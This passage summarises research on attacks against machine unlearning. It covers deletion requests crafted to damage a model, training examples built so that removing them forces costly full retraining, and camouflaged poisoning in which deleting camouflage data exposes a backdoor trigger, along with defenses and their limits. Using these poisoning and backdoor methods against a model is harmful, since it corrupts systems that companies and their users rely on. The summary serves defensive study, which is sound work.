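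Some attackers can damage a model through deletion requests without first poisoning its training data. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes attackers who query a model to work out which deletions would damage it, then submit requests containing slightly altered versions of the data. A company can block these requests by deleting only records that match its own copies. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes attackers who try to waste the company's money by contributing training examples that are hard to remove by approximate methods. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that deleting these examples pushes the estimated error over the permitted limit, which forces the company to retrain the model in full.

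A company cannot refuse all suspicious deletion requests, since most come from people with a right to make them. It can repeat its safety tests after every batch of deletions, but those tests may not include the attacker's trigger. It can also remove everything an account contributed whenever its owner asks to delete part of it, which would remove the poison along with the camouflage, but an attacker can avoid this by using a separate account for each. Private training also helps, because deleting $k$ camouflage examples changes $k$ records, so the same limit of $e^{k\varepsilon}$ applies.

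Such an attack is hard to investigate afterwards because the company, at the attacker's request, has deleted the camouflage that would show someone had planned it.
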